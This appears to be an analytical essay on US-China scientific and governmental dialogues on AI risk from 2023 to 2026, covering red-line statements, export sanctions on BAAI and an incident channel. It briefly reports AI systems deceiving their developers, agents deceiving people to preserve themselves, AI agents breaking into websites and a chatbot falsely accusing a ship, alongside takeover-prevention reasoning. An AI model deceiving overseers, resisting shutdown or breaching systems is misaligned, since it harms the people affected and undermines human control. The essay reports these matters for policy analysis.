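The ties between the two sides were fairly light. They had read each other's books and spoken at the same event, and some of them had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. They had not yet met to agree on what governments or companies should do.

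### Who came back

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and the second in Beijing in March 2024. The table covers the five main Western speakers from June and the Chinese participants who later signed.

| Person | Part in the June conference | Ditchley Park statement | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Dialogue with Yao | Signed (convener) | Signed |
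| Andrew Yao | Dialogue with Russell | Signed (convener) | Signed |
| Zhang Yaqin | Questioned Tegmark | Signed (convener) | Signed |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Questioned Altman | Signed | Signed |
| Max Tegmark | Talk on 9 June | Signed | Did not sign |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Closing lecture | Did not sign | Signed |
| Huang Tiejun | Presented WuDao 3.0 and spoke at the safety forum | Did not sign | Signed |
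| Sam Altman | Opened the safety forum | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Yann LeCun | Talk on 9 June | Did not sign | Did not sign |

CHAI, Russell's research centre, lists 19 signatories for Ditchley Park, five of whom took part in the June conference. Only four of the 19 worked in China, and three of them had been on stage at the conference. The fourth was Zeng Yi, whose centre at BAAI wrote the 2019 principles. Of the other 15, only Russell and Tegmark had spoken in June. The counts of conference participants are minimums because Concordia does not name everyone who spoke at the safety forum.

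The overlap was therefore mostly on the Chinese side. Few senior Chinese scientists spoke publicly about losing control of AI, so anyone organising a meeting on the subject would have invited much the same people even without the conference.

Altman and LeCun, the only company head and the only sceptic among the five, signed neither statement. Their absence made agreement easier to reach but less impressive.

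### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Russell, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Yoshua Bengio convened the first dialogue. Bengio has no confirmed role in the June conference. According to Tsinghua AIR, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met from 18 to 20 October, and only some of them signed the statement.

The signatories warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to require independent audits and to adopt the registration rules and red lines that Zhang Yaqin recommended. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

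This was much more specific than anything Altman had proposed in June. As in Tegmark's comparison with medicines, developers would have to convince regulators that a system would not cross the red lines before releasing it. For the most advanced models, they would also have to do so during training. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy" them. No reliable test of this existed, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly might have had to stop the most advanced work altogether. The statement did not specify the capability level at which these requirements would apply.

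Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* describes a second joint text from the same month, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". The paper warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and made the same request for a third of research budgets. Its 24 authors included Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Hinton, Russell and Krueger. Hinton had therefore already co-authored a paper with two of the Chinese conveners before he joined the dialogues.

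### Beijing, March 2024

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the second dialogue, held on 10 and 11 March, as a partnership between BAAI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI. Huang had already succeeded Zhang Hongjiang as BAAI's chairman. Huang, Zhang and BAAI's new director, Wang Zhongyuan, all signed the statement.

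The scientists agreed that nobody should develop AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. To enforce these red lines, they wanted governments to register large training runs and researchers to develop tests that show when a system is about to cross a line. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed, including people from two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, who had not previously expressed major concerns about the most advanced AI. Their signatures did not bind either company.

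Some of the red lines are easier to apply than others. An inspector could test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. "Seeking power" is harder to define, since an AI agent that asks for access to another computer to finish a task is seeking a little more power. Without an agreed threshold, two governments could both accept the rule and still disagree about what breaks it.

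On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. Hi-Network, summarising a Financial Times report, took the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit government support. The government had at least allowed the meeting and thought it worth attending, but this does not show that it accepted the red lines. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken at the opening of the June conference, gave a speech on AI governance to foreign experts and business leaders in Beijing. He said that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI noted that he announced no new official position.

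Even the signatories did not press all the demands in public. Later that month, Zhang Hongjiang said that developers should spend at least 10% or 15% of their research budgets on safety, although he had signed statements asking for a third. Concordia AI still considered these remarks probably his strongest so far. He may have chosen a figure that Chinese companies might accept.

### The Bletchley summit and the Geneva talks

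Governments had also begun to discuss the most advanced AI. Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu represented China, and Brian Tse was among the Chinese guests from outside government.

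In his speech, Wu called for AI to remain under human control, which reports of his June speech do not mention. Two weeks before the summit, President Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that included the same demand. A vice minister abroad would be expected to repeat it, so the Beijing talks are unlikely to be the reason he raised it.

The British government announced the summit on 7 June, two days before the conference opened, so the conference cannot have caused it. The decision to invite China came later and was controversial in Britain. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes that decision as a strategic calculation by the British government and does not connect it with BAAI.

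On 15 November Xi and President Joe Biden met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, the official Chinese summary listed AI first among the areas of cooperation, while the American summary listed it third but specifically mentioned "the risks of advanced AI systems". The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. According to Project Syndicate, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked mainly on technology policy, led the American side.

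A different unofficial dialogue is more likely to have prepared the way for the Geneva talks. Experts from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University had been discussing AI and national security for years. Participants explain in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads the Tsinghua centre involved. She also signed the Beijing red lines, so she links the security experts to the scientists, but she has no confirmed role in the June conference.

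The Brookings group claims to have helped, and its subject was close to that of the government talks, though participants in a dialogue have a reason to exaggerate its influence and the presidents might have agreed to talk anyway. Nobody involved in Bletchley or Geneva is known to have made a similar claim for BAAI's conference. Siddiqui (2025), who has worked for the Safe AI Forum, describes the scientists' dialogues as complementing the official steps, a much weaker claim than that they caused them.

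### Did the conference lead to the dialogues?

The organisers' accounts do not credit the conference with starting the dialogues. FAR.AI Staff (2023) write in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that FAR.AI organised the Ditchley Park meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, partly to inform talks between governments. FAR.AI adds on a later page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who went on to found the Safe AI Forum, helped develop it. Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, credits the four conveners in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* and begins its account in October 2023.

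Singer and colleagues provide a more independent check, since they interviewed dozens of people about how China came to launch, in February 2025, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They credit the May 2023 statement, the Ditchley Park statement and the Bletchley summit with making AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. The only BAAI conference they mention is the next one, in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded to comments by Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Evidently a BAAI conference could help advance a policy idea, and people remembered when one had.

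The lack of any mention in these accounts is only moderate evidence against the June 2023 conference having been important to the dialogues. Suppose someone first thought it equally likely that the conference had or had not been important. If an important role had a 40% chance of being mentioned in one of these accounts, finding no mention lowers the probability that the conference was important from 50% to about 38%. If the chance of a mention was 80%, the probability falls to about 17%. The 40% figure seems more realistic because organisers rarely record which conversation gave them an idea.

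The earlier contacts mattered more than the conference, since Russell could have approached Yao or Zhang Hongjiang without it. The Bletchley summit also gave the organisers a deadline and an audience, and CHAI presented the Ditchley Park statement as coming "ahead of" the summit. The dialogues would probably have begun at about the same time even if nobody had met in Beijing in June.

The conference may also have contributed in smaller ways. Zhang Yaqin and Tegmark appeared together twice in Beijing that June, and both signed the Ditchley Park statement four months later. There is less evidence of earlier contact between them than between Russell and his Chinese colleagues, so theirs is the tie most likely to have been new. The safety forum also gave BAAI practice in hosting well-known foreigners for a day of talks on extreme risks, which would have made it a natural partner for the March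 meeting. Both suggestions fit the dates, but neither Zhang nor BAAI has confirmed them.

### Is unofficial dialogue useful?

The usual argument for unofficial dialogue is that experts can discuss things that officials cannot. Intergovernmental talks on AI tend to stall over sanctions and technology restrictions, according to an article in China-US Focus. Another article there argues that the most productive talks on military AI will probably stay unofficial, because experts concentrate more on practice than on principles. They have already clarified terms and worked through case studies together. In the same month as the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts held a longer and more detailed exchange in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). *From Geneva* (2026) cites "mutual interest, not mutual trust" as the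 reason Brookings' own dialogue has survived.

Supporters of the dialogues often cite the Pugwash conferences, at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Scientists at Pugwash suggested placing sealed instruments in each country to detect underground tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would be needed. The governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. Scientists can propose more ways to check an agreement, but governments still have to accept one. The scientists did not yet have a method for checking an AI agreement that was as good as a seismometer.

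Unofficial talks also carry risks. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American policy institute IAPS, warns that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or reveal what their own country's systems can do. This is a bigger problem for talks about how to test a model for weapons knowledge than for talks about who should register it. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, still call such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks if organisers run them well. Heide helped to organise the Ditchley Park meeting, so he was not a neutral judge, but he knew the practical difficulties at first hand.

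Critics can also object that the dialogues make their participants look responsible without changing policy. The signatories mostly asked other people to act. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the Beijing statement as applying mainly to governments (*Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A government can send officials to such a meeting, get credit abroad for taking the danger seriously and carry on as before. A company can do the same by letting a senior researcher sign.

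Chinese policy in the following days gives some support to this criticism. On 15 March 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government funder, invited applications for a 38 million yuan (about $5.2 million) programme on new AI methods. One section covered safety and security, but as in previous years it concentrated on problems such as poisoned training data, with little on keeping advanced systems under control. A day later, Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would exempt free open-source models, whereas the Ditchley Park statement had asked for open-source copies to be registered. But the draft would also make developers register large foundation models and test them every year, which is close to what the scientists wanted. The funder and the scholars must have prepared their documents before the Beijing meeting, so the documents show how far Chinese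 policy was from the scientists' demands, not how it responded to them.

The best evidence that the dialogue had an effect comes from Zhipu AI. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in March 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, leading AI developers promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would take safety measures, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join them at the time. ByteDance, whose head of research had also signed the red lines, did not join. The dialogue may have helped persuade Zhang, or he may have signed both times because he already wanted Zhipu to be part of the international discussion.

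## Cooperation and rivalry since mid-2024

The US Commerce Department sanctioned Zhipu in January 2025, despite the company's promise in Seoul, by putting it on the Entity List. It added BAAI about ten weeks later. By then OpenAI had also taken a harder line on China, but the scientists kept meeting. In the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold their own talks on AI risks, while the US tightened its controls on chips.

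### Why the United States blacklisted BAAI

BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025, one of 80 that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that day in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). In its legal notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the bureau accuses BAAI and a firm, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of obtaining or trying to obtain American products "in support of China's military modernization". It alleges that the two developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but the notice gives no evidence and does not specify what each of them did. Their listed addresses include units on the same floor of one building in Zhongguancun. BAAI is known for models, so the charge about chips may mainly concern the other firm.

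Anyone sending BAAI goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The requirement extends to some products made abroad with American technology, which can include advanced chips from Taiwan. BAAI will also find it hard to get off the list, because a committee of officials from several departments must agree unanimously to remove a name, though a majority can add one.

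The listing does not forbid cooperation on published research, which the export rules exempt. The exemption also covers talks at conferences open to the public, so Altman could legally give his 2023 speech again. However, an American laboratory might need a licence to send BAAI unpublished details of how testers got around a model's safeguards.

BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis", according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution" in the statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, although a city commission and a district government had set it up. It also pointed to its openness and its part in international dialogues on AI safety. It had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and its models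 had more than 600 million downloads, according to Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

None of this rules out military work, since armies can download open models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama, which Meta's terms did not allow. The American accusation that BAAI itself developed models for defence is a stronger claim than that soldiers could use them, and outsiders cannot check it without the evidence. Taking part in safety dialogues doesn't settle the matter, because a laboratory can do both safety and military work. OpenAI, for example, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

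### Where the safety discussion went

Tegmark took part again in BAAI's June 2024 conference. Three weeks later, Concordia held its own forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a larger, government-run event that Premier Li Qiang opened that year.

The Shanghai forum spent more time on testing and regulation than the Beijing conference had. Concordia AI (2024) reports that Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western developers, asked for a shared vocabulary so that testers in different countries would use terms the same way. One panel of researchers agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe. Zhang Yaqin suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, although he had endorsed a third by signing the Ditchley Park statement. Ji Weidong, a law professor in Shanghai, still supported a third.

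Western researchers still spoke at BAAI's June 2025 conference after its listing. Yoshua Bengio warned about AI agents that deceive people to preserve themselves, and proposed building systems that explain the world without acting in it. Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, was more relaxed, as LeCun had been in 2023. He argued that calls for central control of AI came from fear, and preferred cooperation among many people and machines with different goals. The conference still included both sides of the debate, but unlike Altman, neither man ran a company that built leading models.

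### OpenAI's policy towards China

In June 2024, a year after Altman's speech, OpenAI emailed developers in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. It had never officially offered the API there, so it was enforcing an old restriction. Microsoft, its main investor, continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud. Altman had asked for shared safety research and not for shared products, so the block did not contradict his speech.

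Altman moved further from his Beijing speech in July 2024, when he described AI in the Washington Post as a contest between democratic and authoritarian visions, with no third option. A year earlier, he had asked Chinese researchers for help. In the article, he called for better security at American laboratories, more data centres and clearer US export rules. But he also wrote that the United States would need to maintain a dialogue with China to set safety norms.

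In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, compared it to Huawei, and warned that the Communist Party could force it to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. Altman had told his Beijing audience that the same rules should apply everywhere, but under a rule based on what a government might order a company to do, a Chinese developer could pass every safety test and still be excluded. The concern is reasonable for software that runs a power grid, but such a rule gives the developer no way to earn trust.

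OpenAI had much more to lose from Chinese competition by then. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal had put Chinese generative AI one to two years behind. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a chatbot leaderboard. People who vote there compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a lead of 39 points means that the stronger model should win

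1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

of the comparisons. Voters' preferences are a poor measure of performance on difficult research or long tasks, but they matter to a company that sells a chatbot. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that competition from Chinese open models had influenced OpenAI's decision to release its own. Zheng's 2023 report on the Beijing speech had linked such releases to safety.

Altman's words are more consistent with competition by a company that still supports safety talks than with a reversal. He kept a place for dialogue with China in the 2024 article, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane later proposed an international body that would include China. But OpenAI gives up almost nothing by supporting dialogue, while the restrictions it requested would remove competitors, and it described those restrictions in far more detail than the dialogue.

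In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that he agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". People can check whether OpenAI keeps this pledge, which they could not do with anything Altman offered in Beijing. But the pledge concerns OpenAI's own models and does not require any agreement with China.

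### Hinton in Shanghai

Hinton spoke in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, at the same annual conference where Concordia had held its forum. He compared people to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it. He said getting rid of AI was impossible, so only training was left. Jin and Qian also report an interview in which he suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. He thought any country that found a way to prevent an AI takeover would be "very happy to share it", because it would not want AI to take over other countries either.

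Tegmark's case for cooperation has a weakness, which is that a country that learned to control superintelligence would again have a reason to race. Hinton argues that that country would also have a reason to give the method away, because its rival might build superintelligence first and lose control of it.

Suppose two countries are racing and one discovers a method that halves the risk of losing control, from 10% to 5%. Score its result as 4 if it wins and keeps control, 0 if its rival does, and −100 if either country loses control. Suppose also that the method makes AI more useful, so sharing it helps the rival to catch up:

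| | Keep the method secret | Share it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival builds superintelligence first | 40% | 50% |
| Risk of losing control if the rival is first | 10% | 5% |
| Risk of losing control if this country is first | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 7% | 5% |
| Expected score | −4.7 | −3.1 |

Sharing is better here even though the country loses its lead. It would remain better unless it raised the rival's chance of winning above about 93%. But a government that considered defeat as bad as extinction would keep the method secret if sharing helped its rival at all. Hinton assumed that governments fear a takeover far more than they fear each other.

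He also spoke of countries, but private companies hold most of the relevant methods. A company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and keeps most of the profit from a better product, so it has less reason to share methods than its government does.

Just before the conference, Hinton had joined the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety, also in Shanghai. He, Russell, Yao and Bengio were among more than 20 people who signed its statement. They asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, governments to agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. At the previous dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, participants had asked countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. The requests had changed little since 2023, but in Shanghai the signatories could cite experiments in which models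 had deceived their developers.

Russell stayed for the main conference, where he said he did not want digital intelligence to replace biological intelligence, according to Huanqiu. Its article about the debate also quotes Zhong Xinlong, who studies AI at a Chinese government-backed research institute. Zhong warned that restrictions based on unclear, distant risks could make China miss a valuable period for development. He thought ignoring the risks was equally wrong, but his main concern was industrial growth, as Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui's had been in June 2023.

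In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called in a short statement for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang Yaqin all signed. The ban went much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and this time the Chinese signatories included people used to drafting such texts with Western colleagues. No government has adopted the ban.

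### The September 2026 agreement

Governments made less progress than the scientists in the two years after the Geneva talks. At Concordia's 2024 forum, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University acknowledged that the two sides might have expected different things from those talks. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

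The next substantial step was an exchange on AI between Chinese and US teams during trade negotiations in New York in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchange candid and constructive. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the exchange.

Huxiu connects the talks to an incident that CNN had reported two days earlier. During the conflict with Iran that spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst recognised the mistake. The incident shows why the two countries might want a way to explain accidents to each other. But Huxiu admits that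 neither government has said the incident led to the talks, and the evidence for the connection is the timing.

The agreement followed within a week, after Xi visited Washington. The American text appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it alongside the Chinese text. Both texts establish a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

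In their texts, the Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese an "AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the governments agreed to discuss the machines Hinton and Tegmark had warned about. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump said that Xi seemed to like the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

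### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are a good place to start because sharing them does little to reduce either country's lead.

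The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but "involved" is a weak requirement, since the analyst who used the chatbot was involved in the operation against the cargo ship. A confrontation was prevented because a second person had the time and authority to reject the chatbot's report. Xi made a more general request, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that the countries coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

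Trump also announced "joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them. When a reporter asked what minimal guardrails would mean, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

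Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where companies can rent computing power. China objected but did not cancel the meeting. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Hinton had likewise hoped countries could compete on capability while cooperating on control, but he wanted them to share research, which the presidents have not promised to do.

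The presidents' meeting was separate from the formal AI dialogue, which some earlier reports had also expected to take place in Shenzhen. United Daily News gives 27 November as the date of the next round. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had called this approach "safety in parallel" at Concordia's 2024 forum. It does not depend on trust, but it gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing.

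### What would make an incident channel work?

Both governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, into one of its health data portals.

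Triolo thought that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Huxiu describes a related dispute over who would judge what counted as a serious threat to national security. If each country sets its own threshold, either can keep an embarrassing accident secret.

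The channel's hardest task would be to show that an attack was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how either country could assure the other of this. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. A call from Washington saying that it was an accident changes nothing if a guilty government would make the same call. But suppose Washington also sends records of what the agents did, which an innocent government could always provide and a guilty one could fake convincingly only one time in five. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to

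(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

The channel would therefore need to carry evidence as well as messages. That evidence would come from the company's own systems and could reveal how its best models work, information that American export policy tries to keep from China. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected such information.
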